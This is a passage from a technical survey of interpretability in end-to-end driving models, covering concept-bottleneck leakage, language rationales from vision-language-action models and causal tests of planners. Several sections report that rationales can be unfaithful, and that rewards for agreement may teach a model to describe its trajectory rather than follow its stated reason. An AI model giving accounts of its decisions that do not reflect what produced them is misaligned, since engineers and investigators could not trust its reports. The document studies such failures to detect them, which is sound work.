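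Some remedies try to remove the extra information. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) obtains soft concepts by Monte-Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction with random parts of the network switched off. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a training penalty that pushes each concept's representation zⱼ to be minimal, meaning that it contains information only about that concept. A minimal representation satisfies I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0, which means that once the true concept cⱼ is known, zⱼ provides no further information about the image x, a condition that the values 0.91 and 0.97 fail.

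Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and proposes training the model to make good decisions when every concept has its true value. In the pedestrian example, this would teach the planner to brake sensibly at a value of exactly 1, so a correction would no longer make the car accelerate. The planner could still respond to the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, and glare could still cause errors. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that data shifts and misleading shortcuts are legitimate worries but sets them aside as problems of deep networks in general, whereas a car manufacturer has to address them.

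### Driving interfaces from strict to loose

Most driving models have a richer interface than a handful of named concepts, but the same reasoning applies. The table compares four interfaces, from strictest to loosest, for the case where the reported value for the pedestrian at the van is correct.

| Interface to the planner | What the correct value rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
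| Hard object list | The planner lacked her position; two scenes with the same list led to different plans | The list omits something important; the planner handles a correct list badly |
| Soft occupancy | The planner lacked her position | The plan responds to small differences in probability that have another cause |
| Object queries | Her query lacked her position | The planner ignores the position, or responds to something else in the query |
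| Object queries and a BEV bypass | Her query lacked her position | The planner ignores the query altogether and responds to the BEV feature |

The hard list is a strict bottleneck only if its numbers are coarse. Suppose it gives positions to the nearest centimetre and the specification allows an error of 10 centimetres either way. Each coordinate then has 21 acceptable values, enough to carry about 4.4 bits of other information. With 30 road users and two coordinates each, a list that is correct in every entry could carry over 260 bits. A jointly trained planner could learn to use this extra information. A planner trained only on true positions can't learn such a code, which is an advantage of modular stacks in which developers build the planner separately.

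The risk of leakage through soft occupancy depends largely on the planner that uses the grid. A neural planner can respond to any pattern of probabilities. P3 uses a fixed formula with positive weights, so it rules out the inverted code in the braking example, where greater confidence led to lighter braking.

Object queries are a much looser bottleneck, because two queries can decode to identical boxes and still lead to different plans. They resemble the vector-valued concepts in *Measuring What Matters*, which leaked more information than single-number concepts did.

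In a model with a BEV bypass, such as UniAD, the plan could depend on information outside the query even if the query itself contained no leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such a bypass as a form of leakage because the decision stage becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unrestricted representation of the input.

### Driving models with concept layers

Few researchers have built driving models as explicit concept bottlenecks. In *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2024) present a model that predicts control commands over a sequence of frames from a layer of human-readable concepts, which serve as its visual features. They wanted to determine whether a change in steering or following distance results from something in the scene or from a change in the driver's preferences.

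Echterhoff and colleagues report performance competitive with latent visual features. This suggests that named concepts can hold enough information to predict these commands, a much narrower task than planning a path through traffic. It does not establish that the model uses the concepts as their names suggest, because the leaky bird models were competitive too. This matters a great deal for the intended use because, if a driver's habits leak into the value for a concept about the scene, a change in the driver's preferences will appear in the model's concept values as a change in the scene. A test would set one concept to a chosen value, hold the others fixed and recompute the command.

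*Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models*, Peng's thesis at the University of Virginia, also adds concept bottleneck layers to driving models. *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors* (Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) uses a bottleneck outside the driving decision to check whether a detector's output is plausible. The concepts in such a check don't have to contain everything a planner needs, so gaps in them do less harm.

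*Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) looks for concepts in an end-to-end model that has no bottleneck. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents latent features as a combination of a few active components from a large dictionary. It then links those components to the scores of individual candidate trajectories. This keeps the model's full capacity and may reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. But people assign meanings to the components afterwards, so no specification fixes in advance when a component should be active. Koh and colleagues also argue that an engineer who finds a pattern in a finished network that predicts a concept well cannot tell from it how to change that concept alone.

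### Information that a strict interface discards

Designers of end-to-end models object that driving depends on details that no practical list of concepts contains. A pedestrian who has looked at the car is less likely to step out than one who is reading a phone, and a car needs more distance to stop on a wet road than on a dry one. If the interface has no field for gaze or road surface, the planner must treat these cases alike, even when the camera clearly shows the difference.

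A strict interface loses nothing relevant to the decision when I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the camera input X provides no further information about the correct decision Y once the concepts C are known. Developers can get closer to this condition by adding concepts. Road surface is a good candidate because engineers can measure friction as a single number, and a planner can use an estimate of it in a known formula. Gaze is harder to add because labellers would have to judge it from a few pixels. No list of concepts will cover every detail that could matter.

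One compromise is to keep the named concepts and add an explicit residual channel for everything else. Havasi and colleagues use a "side-channel" of extra, unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns. When only some of the concepts were available, hard models with this channel were as accurate as soft joint models. Koh and colleagues had warned that such a channel might make corrections ineffective, because it could carry its own version of the corrected concept. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, corrections remained effective, though slightly less so for birds when the model had only one or two groups of named attributes. Those experiments used hospital records and bird photographs, which are far simpler than traffic, so the warning still applies to driving.

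Havasi and colleagues also measure how much of the relevant information the concepts supply:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

If the concepts provide 0.6 bits about whether to brake, and the concepts and camera together provide 0.8, then C is 0.75, and the remaining quarter of the information is available only through the residual channel. A value of 1 means that the camera adds no information beyond the concepts. But C is an average over a dataset, so a model could have a C of 0.99 and still depend on the residual channel in the rare scenes where someone steps out from behind a van.

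Their method also uses a small extra network to estimate what the side-channel would usually contain given the concepts alone, so the model can predict without the information that only the image supplies. Applied to a planner, this would give two trajectories for the same scene, one with that information and one without. The difference between them would show how much that information had changed that plan.

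Developers could also cap the residual's influence. For braking, the command might be

a = f(ĉ) + r, with −δ ≤ r ≤ δ

where r is the residual network's contribution. If the concepts call for 3.5 m/s² and δ is 0.5, the car stops from 30 km/h in between 8.7 and 11.6 metres, whatever the residual network has learned. An engineer can add the extra 1.7 metres to the safety margin without understanding the network at all. ST-P3's final adjustment from the front camera is a residual channel without a stated limit of this kind. The difficulty lies in choosing δ: a pedestrian's gaze might justify a change of 3 m/s², and a cap low enough to make the residual harmless would also prevent the car from making full use of it.

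## Language rationales from driving models

A written rationale is not limited to a fixed list of concepts. A model that writes sentences can mention a pedestrian's phone or a wet road without having a separate output for either. Most models that write such sentences while driving are vision-language-action (VLA) models. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, give their general form as

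a = H(F(x))

The input x contains camera images, the car's motion and any instructions in words. F is a large vision-language model, and H is an action head that turns F's latent features into a driving action a, usually a trajectory.

F writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it attends to the images and all earlier tokens. Action heads vary more. Some output waypoints as further text, some pick short movements from a fixed codebook, and some generate a trajectory by diffusion.

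### Four arrangements of text and trajectory

Whether the text c can affect the action a depends on which the model computes first and on what the action head receives.

| Arrangement | What the model computes while driving | Can the text change the current plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Text after the action | a from x, then c from x and a | No |
| Text first | c from x, then a from x and c | Yes |
| Side by side | c and a separately, from shared features | No |
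| Text in training only | a from x | No, because there is no text |

A rationale can constrain the plan only if the model generates the rationale first. Even then, the model can compute the plan directly from the images, so the rationale may have no effect on the plan.

In many designs, the action head attends to the latent features at each word's position, which depend on the images as well as on the word. The same sentence about two different scenes therefore gives the action head different inputs, and scene information that the sentence leaves out can leak through to it.

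When developers use text only in training, the text loss shapes the shared features in the same way as the loss from a box head. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model trained this way may keep the performance gains of reasoning but lose its faithfulness. A rationale is faithful if the reason it gives actually produced the action.

### Where the main systems fit

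Wayve's LINGO-1 (2023) comments on driving but does not drive, so its text can only come after the action. Its successor, LINGO-2, both comments and drives. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes it as able to output commentary along with a future trajectory, which fits three of the four arrangements. LINGO-2 can also take language as an input, but obeying an instruction such as "turn left" does not show that it uses its own commentary to drive.

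*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo's EMMA writes a four-part rationale before its waypoints. EMMA also outputs the waypoints as text, so they can depend on every earlier word.

DriveLM is both a dataset and a model. The dataset's questions form a graph from perception through prediction to planning, and the model answers them in that order, using earlier answers as context for later ones. This is also a text-first design. But DriveLM's language scores compare the answers with reference answers, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a high score does not show that the answers affect the driving.

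Whether SimLingo is text-first is less clear. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as writing a commentary on what to do and why before it predicts actions, but NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) lists it among models that mostly react without explicit reasoning.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". A diffusion decoder then attends to the features of both the sentence and the images to generate a trajectory of about six seconds. ORION, a research model, writes answers to several questions and condenses the result into a single planning token, which its planner uses to generate the trajectory. AutoVLA writes its reasoning and then continues the same sequence with action tokens.

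OmniDrive produces its plan and its reasoning text side by side, since its planning head does not receive the text. *OneDrive* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places the planning queries before the text in a sequence where each item can attend only to earlier ones, so the text can use the plan but not the reverse. In its planning-only mode, the model skips its later layers and takes 156 milliseconds instead of 264.

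### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo's rationales

Older datasets of driving explanations contain vague advice such as "be cautious" and irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some labellers also saw the whole video clip, so their explanations could cite events that happened after the driver's decision. For Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA combined automatic labelling with human review to produce what it calls Chain of Causation labels, which link each specific driving decision to evidence visible up to that moment. These labels are still inferences about why the recorded driver acted, because they are based on watching the recording.

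NVIDIA first trained the model to imitate these labels and the recorded driving. It then used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Another large reasoning model graded the rationales, and further rewards encouraged safe trajectories and agreement between the text and the trajectory. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that reinforcement learning improved reasoning quality by 45 per cent and agreement by 37 per cent. According to Nguyen and colleagues, NVIDIA did not publish how it measured agreement. Yu and colleagues describe a similar reward in a later system, WorkDrive, which labels the model's sideways manoeuvre and rewards a trajectory that matches the label.

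A model can earn a reward for agreement between its rationale and its trajectory either by making the trajectory follow the rationale or by learning to describe the trajectory it would have chosen anyway. Yu and colleagues also cite Foutter and colleagues' human evaluation of Alpamayo models, in which reinforcement learning often improved the trajectories while the rationales stayed the same or got worse.

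NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter model, in March 2026. Its training included reinforcement learning, according to NVIDIA's catalogue entry *alpamayo 1 5 10b*. The newest version listed in NVIDIA's *LLM Info* is Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026. It has about three times as many parameters and also outputs its intended manoeuvre as a label, according to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development* describes it as a teacher from which developers can train smaller models for the car. If a smaller model writes no text, the teacher's rationale for a scene doesn't record how the car made its decision.

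### Why agreement is weaker than dependence

Suppose a car approaches a crossing with a red light and a waiting pedestrian. The model outputs the rationale "yielding to the pedestrian" and a trajectory that slows down. The rationale passes a factual check because there is a pedestrian, and it passes a check against the trajectory because the car slows as the text implies.

But the car may be slowing only for the red light. Red lights and pedestrians often occur together in training data, so the sentence and the braking could both come from the shared features, as in the common-cause diagram. An engineer can investigate this by editing the images and rerunning the model.

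| Scene | Plan depends on the light | Plan depends on the pedestrian | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Slows | Slows | Slows |
| Pedestrian removed, light red | Slows | Drives on | Slows |
| Pedestrian present, light green | Drives on | Slows | Slows |
| Pedestrian removed, light green | Drives on | Drives on | Drives on |

All three possibilities look the same in the original scene, and the text agrees with the trajectory in each. The difference matters when someone steps onto the crossing while the light is green, because a car that depends only on the light will not slow down.

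Editing the rationale while keeping the images fixed tests whether the plan depends on the text. For example, a car might brake and give a pedestrian as the reason. If an engineer replaces that rationale with "the road is clear" and gets the same trajectory, the rationale had no detectable influence on that plan. If the car now drives on, the plan depends on the text. The rationale may still give the wrong cause, because a red light could have prompted the sentence about the pedestrian, which then caused the braking.

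Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, test whether models can identify causes in a scene. They call an object active if removing it over the previous two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. In their example, a green light is active, a pedestrian beside the crossing could become active by stepping out, and a parked car on the shoulder is irrelevant. They asked 13 models 7,285 questions. The best model got 70.6 per cent right, and four scored below random guessing. Across the models, scores on the questions did not correlate with trajectory accuracy on a further 1,000 altered scenes. The answer key describes the recorded scene, so a model can answer correctly even if its own trajectory depends on something else.

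### Comparing the text with the trajectory

Yu and colleagues collected 150 rationales from Alpamayo 1.5, each paired with a trajectory, in simulations that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. They counted a rationale as reliable if its claims about the scene were correct, its manoeuvre was safe and its reasoning made sense. A third of the rationales failed, and 43 of those 50 included a claim the images did not support. Rationales were reliable in 61 of 75 cases about keeping to the lane, but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and the selection favoured variety, so these rates may not match those in ordinary driving.

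The trajectory matched the stated manoeuvre for 74 of the 100 reliable rationales. Two of those 74 trajectories were unsafe, compared with seven of the 26 that did not match.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement on left and right. When Alpamayo 1.5 stated a sideways direction, its trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes. The test probably understates Alpamayo's agreement because it uses only the trajectory's end point. A car that moves left around a parked van and returns to its lane ends up in the middle, and on a bend the end point depends mostly on the road's curve.

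### Changing the text

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber directly compared how well a model's text agrees with its driving with how much the driving depends on that text. They ran ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA driving simulator and replaced the models' text while keeping the other inputs fixed. As a control, they put each model's original text through the same procedure, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

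ORION's actions agreed best with its text. At low speed, they matched in 96.5 per cent of cases when the text called for acceleration and in 85.7 per cent when it called for slowing. In a test of whether ORION's plan depends on its text, one text it had written while braking was inserted at every step on an empty road. This shortened the planned distance in 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres over three seconds. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, at 81.4 per cent and 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened the plan by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affects ORION's trajectory, but apparently not through its meaning.

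Alpamayo 1.5 had lower agreement but responded in the expected direction. On an empty road, a false rationale about a stopped car shortened the distance the model planned to travel in two seconds by 0.39 metres, and one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers repeated the false stopped-car text throughout a drive, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds.

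They also placed real obstacles in the road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Without that text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. A rationale that affects the plan is better evidence of why the car acted, but an error in it can cause a crash. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness.

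Alpamayo's training data came from real roads, so CARLA's artificial images may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of its responses as upper limits. This objection does not apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

Manalu and colleagues tested the same three models and AutoVLA on real images, using 799 scenes from DriveLM and 349 from an NVIDIA dataset. They deleted the rationale, filled its space with meaningless tokens, or changed the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, since any new wording might shift the trajectory a little. For scale, they also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

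The two middle columns below show the extra movement as a percentage of the movement caused by blanking the cameras, calculated from the published distances.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted (%) | Decision rewritten (%) | Cameras blanked (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 8.3 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | −0.7 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 25.9 | 10.1 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 6.8 | 14.9 | 3.24 |
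| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 0.2 | 19.5 | 3.28 |

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's rationale changed its trajectory hardly more than paraphrasing it did, but contradicting the rationale moved the trajectory by an extra 0.64 metres on average. Testing deletion alone would wrongly suggest that the model ignores the rationale. The decoder can probably reach a similar plan from the images without one. AutoVLA, by contrast, needs some text where the rationale goes but responds less to what the text means.

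Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are only weakly linked, because rewriting a decision has at most a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That conclusion may be too strong for Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and an average can hide a few scenes in which the text determines whether the car brakes.

Both groups found a stronger response to meaning in Alpamayo 1.5 than in the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which they describe as lacking the reinforcement-learning stage. Manalu and colleagues state that the two models differ only in this stage, which would suggest that it strengthened the response. But Nguyen and colleagues report that version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison does not show which change caused the difference.

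### Removing images and objects

Another way to test a rationale is to remove the evidence it supposedly describes. Xie, Kong and colleagues did this in DriveBench (2025), which has 20,498 questions about 19,200 driving images. They tested 12 vision-language models with clean images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even without images, relying on general knowledge or hints in the question. A plausible answer about a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence that the model detected one. DriveBench tests only the answers, so it doesn't show whether they affect a trajectory.

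Song and colleagues, whose work Manalu and colleagues summarise, trained driving models with and without reasoning and images. Planning stayed strong without either, but got worse without the other information the models received as text. They call the reasoning a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator". Like UniAD's retraining ablations, this comparison cannot show whether a finished model uses its rationale.

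Manalu and colleagues erased a single object that a trained model's rationale had mentioned from the input images, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such edits for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. None of the new rationales mentioned the missing object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that these models base the objects in their rationales on the images, at least in scenes where they mention a single removable object. The new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre stated in the new rationale, but Manalu and colleagues do not report how often the two differed.

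Yu and colleagues report that Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that trajectories moved 5.3 times as far when the rationale changed as when it stayed the same. This result supports using a changed rationale as a warning sign, but it doesn't establish that the trajectory depends on the rationale, because the disturbance could have changed both through their shared features.

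### The uses of a rationale and its cost in time

Rationales can include causes that no separate head was trained to detect. Manalu and colleagues quote Alpamayo texts about a toll-gate signal turning green and about construction barricades blocking the lane. A box head trained on ten classes cannot label a toll-gate signal unless its developers add a class for it.

This makes rationales useful for searching and sorting recorded drives, even when they are not faithful. An engineer can find every scene where the rationale mentions barricades, or where it mentions a pedestrian but the model did not slow down. In the sample that Yu and colleagues labelled, 100 trajectories had reliable rationales, and nine of those were unsafe. Reviewing only the 26 mismatched trajectories would have found seven of the nine, but people first had to identify the unreliable rationales.

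If a car hit a pedestrian after its model gave the rationale "keep lane since the road is clear", that rationale would give investigators a lead. They could check whether the pedestrian was also missing from the model's bounding boxes and latent features, then edit the text and images to find out what affected the plan.

Writing text takes time, however. Gu and colleagues used structured explanations of 300 to 500 tokens. Their smallest model's 6.4-second trajectories were on average 3.76 metres from the recorded ones without an explanation and 2.95 metres with one, but the explanation increased the time per plan from 1.7 to 11.3 seconds. Writing independent parts of the explanation in parallel cut this to 4.7 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h travels 39 metres. They note that driving systems often need a new plan at least ten times a second.

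Alpamayo-R1's rationales are much shorter, and NVIDIA reports a total delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests, during which a car at the same speed would travel 0.8 metres. NVIDIA also reports that the model left the road 35 per cent less often in simulation than a version that output only trajectories. Some of that gain may come from what the shared network learned during training. If so, the model could keep that part of the gain without writing any text on the road.

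*AutoMoT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay by running the language part less often than the planner. The planner attends to stored features from the language part, and its training includes examples in which its images are half a second or a full second newer than the language part's. If the pedestrian steps out from behind the van during that interval, she cannot appear in the latest rationale, even if the planner brakes for her.

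## Tests of whether the planner depends on an intermediate output

To test whether the plan depends on a bounding box, an engineer has to change the box and see whether the plan changes too. Testing the box head is not enough, because the planner may not use a box even when it is accurate.

### Information that is present but unused

A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train on the latent features of a trained network to predict a labelled quantity, such as where a neighbouring car will be in one second. It works like an auxiliary head, except that training it does not change the network. If the probe predicts well, the features contain the information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

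*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that plans from one front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction. The researchers sorted the model's internal features into groups without using labels, and the groups identified the instruction (left, right or straight on) with 98.3 per cent accuracy. But the instruction is an input to the query they analysed, so the high accuracy mainly means that the instruction was still present after four layers of processing. When they varied the inputs separately, the camera image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in these features, while the instruction and past motion, without the image, accounted for 67 per cent.

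A planner can fail to act on an accurate intermediate output. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) reports tests in a simulator built from real recordings, where a stationary car blocked the road. UniAD detected the car about 97 per cent of the time at distances of 5 to 25 metres, but with its occupancy optimiser switched off, it hit the car in 87.8 per cent of runs. A simple rule that braked for any object UniAD detected less than two seconds ahead had a collision rate of 9.6 per cent. UniAD's detections were therefore good enough to prevent most of these crashes, but its planner did not act on them.

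### Total effect and the effect through the output

Take two versions of the same scene. In version 0, nobody is behind the van. In version 1, the pedestrian steps out and everything else stays the same. Let z₀ and z₁ be the latent features in the two versions, b₀ and b₁ the lists of decoded boxes, and P(z, b) the plan that the model computes from features z and boxes b. The total effect of the pedestrian on the plan is

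total effect = P(z₁, b₁) − P(z₀, b₀)

To find the part that passes through the box, the engineer runs the empty scene, replaces its box list with the one from the pedestrian scene and holds the features fixed:

effect of adding the box = P(z₀, b₁) − P(z₀, b₀)

Statisticians call this the natural indirect effect. The engineer can also start from the scene with the pedestrian and take her box away:

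effect of removing the box = P(z₁, b₁) − P(z₁, b₀)

The two effects can differ. Suppose the plan is a deceleration, and the complete model brakes at 3.5 m/s² when the pedestrian appears and not at all when she is absent. The table gives the deceleration for four possible planners.

| Planner | No pedestrian, no box | No pedestrian, box added | Pedestrian, box removed | Pedestrian and box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
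| Reads only the box | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Reads only the features | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Brakes if either shows her | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Brakes only if both show her | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

The total effect is 3.5 m/s² in every row. When the planner reads only the box, the whole effect passes through it, so the box is a constraining output. When the planner reads only the features, adding or removing the box changes nothing, and the box is an accompanying output.

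The last two planners show why an engineer needs both tests. If the planner brakes when either source shows the pedestrian, removing the box has no effect, and the engineer might conclude that the planner never reads it. If the planner brakes only when both sources show the pedestrian, adding the box has no effect, even though the car cannot brake without it.

A learned planner may respond erratically to combinations that rarely occur in training, such as an empty road with a pedestrian's box. P3's fixed cost formula does not have this problem, because its response to any grid is known in advance. For a learned planner, an engineer can also test smaller edits, such as moving an existing box by a metre, which more closely resemble ordinary detection errors.

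### Tests in order of strength

The weakest test compares the head's errors with the plan's errors. If the car plans badly mainly in scenes where the box is missing, the planner might depend on the box, but low sun could also have caused both errors. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used probes to trace what driving models represented before simulated collisions. In a model trained to imitate human drivers, the signal for a vehicle close to the car became clearly concentrated only in the last second. The model may have crashed because it detected the danger too late, but a scene that is hard to interpret could also produce both a late signal and a poor plan.

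An engineer can intervene by removing a pedestrian's query, or replacing it with a neutral vector, and rerunning the planner. If the plan changes, it depended on something in that query. However, the deletion removes both the latent feature from which the head decodes the box and any other information in the query, such as the pedestrian's posture or coat. A planner that never uses decoded boxes would also respond to the deletion, so the test does not show that the planner uses the box.

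Swapping features between two scenes avoids one weakness of deletion, which is that the network may never have encountered a neutral vector in that place. Researchers call this activation patching. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines its result as

AcP = M(a ← a_clean) − M(a_corrupt)

M is a number calculated from the output, such as the planned deceleration. The "corrupted" run could be the empty scene and the "clean" run the scene with the pedestrian. The engineer runs the empty scene again but inserts an activation a_clean from the clean run, for example the pedestrian's query. If the deceleration rises from 0 to 2.8 m/s², her query is enough to produce 80 per cent of the total effect. The query contains far more than her box, so this test identifies an influential latent feature rather than a readable one. Each layer and position tested also needs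 another run.

The strongest test edits only the decoded output. The engineer runs the network until it outputs a bounding box, stores all the features, changes the box and runs the rest of the network. This directly measures the effects of adding or removing the box. The test is easiest when the architecture passes decoded values separately from the features, as SparseDrive does with its anchor boxes. The version of UniAD that Shen and colleagues modified also allows it. An engineer could change a pedestrian's coordinates where the object queries pass them to the motion queries and check whether the plan changes accordingly, although the motion queries also read the sensor features directly.

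### Causal confusion

A planner can depend on the wrong things even when its boxes are correct. A model trained by imitation can learn to use anything that predicts the human driver's actions, including things that do not cause them. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in 2019. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard example, in which a light comes on when the driver brakes. If the model can see the light, it may learn to brake because the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driving well but fails when it has to drive. Giving a model more information can therefore make it drive worse.

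In road scenes, the misleading cue may be the setting. Suppose drivers brake in 50 per cent of scenes on narrow streets and 10 per cent on wide ones, whether or not there is a parked van. If 80 per cent of scenes with a van are on narrow streets, drivers brake in 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42 per cent of them. A model could learn to brake for vans, although vans have no effect here. The standard correction, called backdoor adjustment, averages over the settings as they occur in all scenes:

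P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) P(c)

Y is the driving decision, S is what the model perceives, and c is the setting. The expression do(S) means that someone sets S instead of observing it. If only 20 per cent of all scenes are on narrow streets, the adjusted rate for vans is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18 per cent, the same as the rate over all scenes.

CausalVAD (2026) builds an approximation of this adjustment into the planner. According to Guo and colleagues, the method learns a dictionary of typical contexts and uses it to adjust the queries during retraining. PLUTO and PlanTF are trained with the vehicle ahead or the car's own motion hidden in some examples, to keep them from relying too heavily on either. Retraining may improve a planner, but it produces new weights, so an engineer cannot use it to learn what the planner in an existing car depends on.

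Some finished models show signs of causal confusion. When Jeon and colleagues removed all other vehicles from simulated scenes, their models left the road more often and made less progress, though an empty road should be easier. Models that write rationales can show it too. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), the models received the motion history as text, and a small sideways error in it shifted the planned path sideways, while one model's stated reasoning stayed correct.

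### CADET and its audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues, at the carmaker Geely and a partner institute, designed CADET to look for causal confusion in a finished planner without retraining it. It removes one query at a time and measures how far the plan moves:

rᵢ = ‖f(Q, e) − f(Q without i, e)‖

Q is the set of queries, e is the state of the car and f is the planner. CADET divides each rᵢ by the largest in the scene, so the normalised influence Iᵢ lies between 0 and 1. High influence alone does not reveal a mistake, because a planner should depend heavily on a pedestrian in its path. CADET therefore also estimates whether each object could physically matter:

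ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence, πᵢ is how far the object or its expected path overlaps the car's corridor, and τᵢ rises as the time to collision falls. The weight ωᵢ depends on the type of object and can be higher for pedestrians and cyclists. Guo and colleagues call ρ a physics prior, because it comes from geometry and speed instead of patterns in the driving data. The final score is

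PCRᵢ = Iᵢ (1 − ρᵢ)(1 + λσᵢ)

σᵢ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as sun, rain and night, and λ sets the weight of σᵢ. CADET sets the score to zero if ρ is at least 0.6, and flags an object when its score exceeds 0.5.

Real recordings do not label a planner's mistaken dependencies, so Guo and colleagues first tested CADET on a mock planner with known faults. The planner braked for real hazards, but also for roadside mailboxes and, in sunny scenes, for billboards. They generated 400 scenes with 1,781 objects, and the planner mistakenly depended on 255 of those objects. The average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a ρ of 0.06. Without the σ term, its score would be 0.84 × 0.94, or 0.79, which is high enough to be flagged. The average vehicle in the car's path had an influence of 0.76, but its ρ of 0.78 kept it from being flagged.

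Precision is the share of flagged objects that are mistaken dependencies, recall is the share of mistaken dependencies that the method flags, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physics prior only | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Variation between conditions only | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET's combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

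These results support combining influence with geometry, because influence alone also flags real hazards and the physics prior alone also flags trees that the planner ignores. But the mock planner's faults involved objects such as mailboxes and billboards, which mostly stand still outside the car's path, and CADET is meant to detect faults of this kind. The F1 of 0.92 therefore does not measure how well CADET would find other kinds of fault, such as braking too little for pedestrians in dark coats.

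Guo and colleagues also identified a problem with measuring repairs. A repair can hide the flagged objects from the planner, and a test can then check whether the plan has become more stable when irrelevant objects are removed. If the repair has already hidden every object with a low ρ and the test removes those same objects, the plan doesn't change and the stability score is a perfect 1.00. They therefore added new irrelevant objects that were not in the earlier audit. By this measure, CADET's repair raised stability from 0.82 to 0.97. Hiding every object with a low ρ scored 0.99, but hid 67 per cent of all objects, compared with 13 per cent for CADET.

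They then audited SparseDrive, whose planner uses queries for road users, on 81 frames from nuScenes containing 4,016 agent queries. Removing a physically relevant agent changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5 per cent, a ratio of 9.46. If a 4.6 per cent change brought every waypoint of a 25-metre plan closer, the plan would be about 1.2 metres shorter. SparseDrive's plan therefore depends much more on relevant agents than on irrelevant ones.

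The most influential irrelevant agent in each frame averaged 0.048, slightly more than the average relevant agent. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of occasional severe causal confusion. Comparing a maximum with an average exaggerates the problem. Each frame has about 50 audited agents, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of many small, noisy values will usually be well above their mean. The breakdown of the same frames also contains only 64 relevant agents, fewer than one per frame. A fairer comparison would use the most influential relevant agent in each frame that has one.

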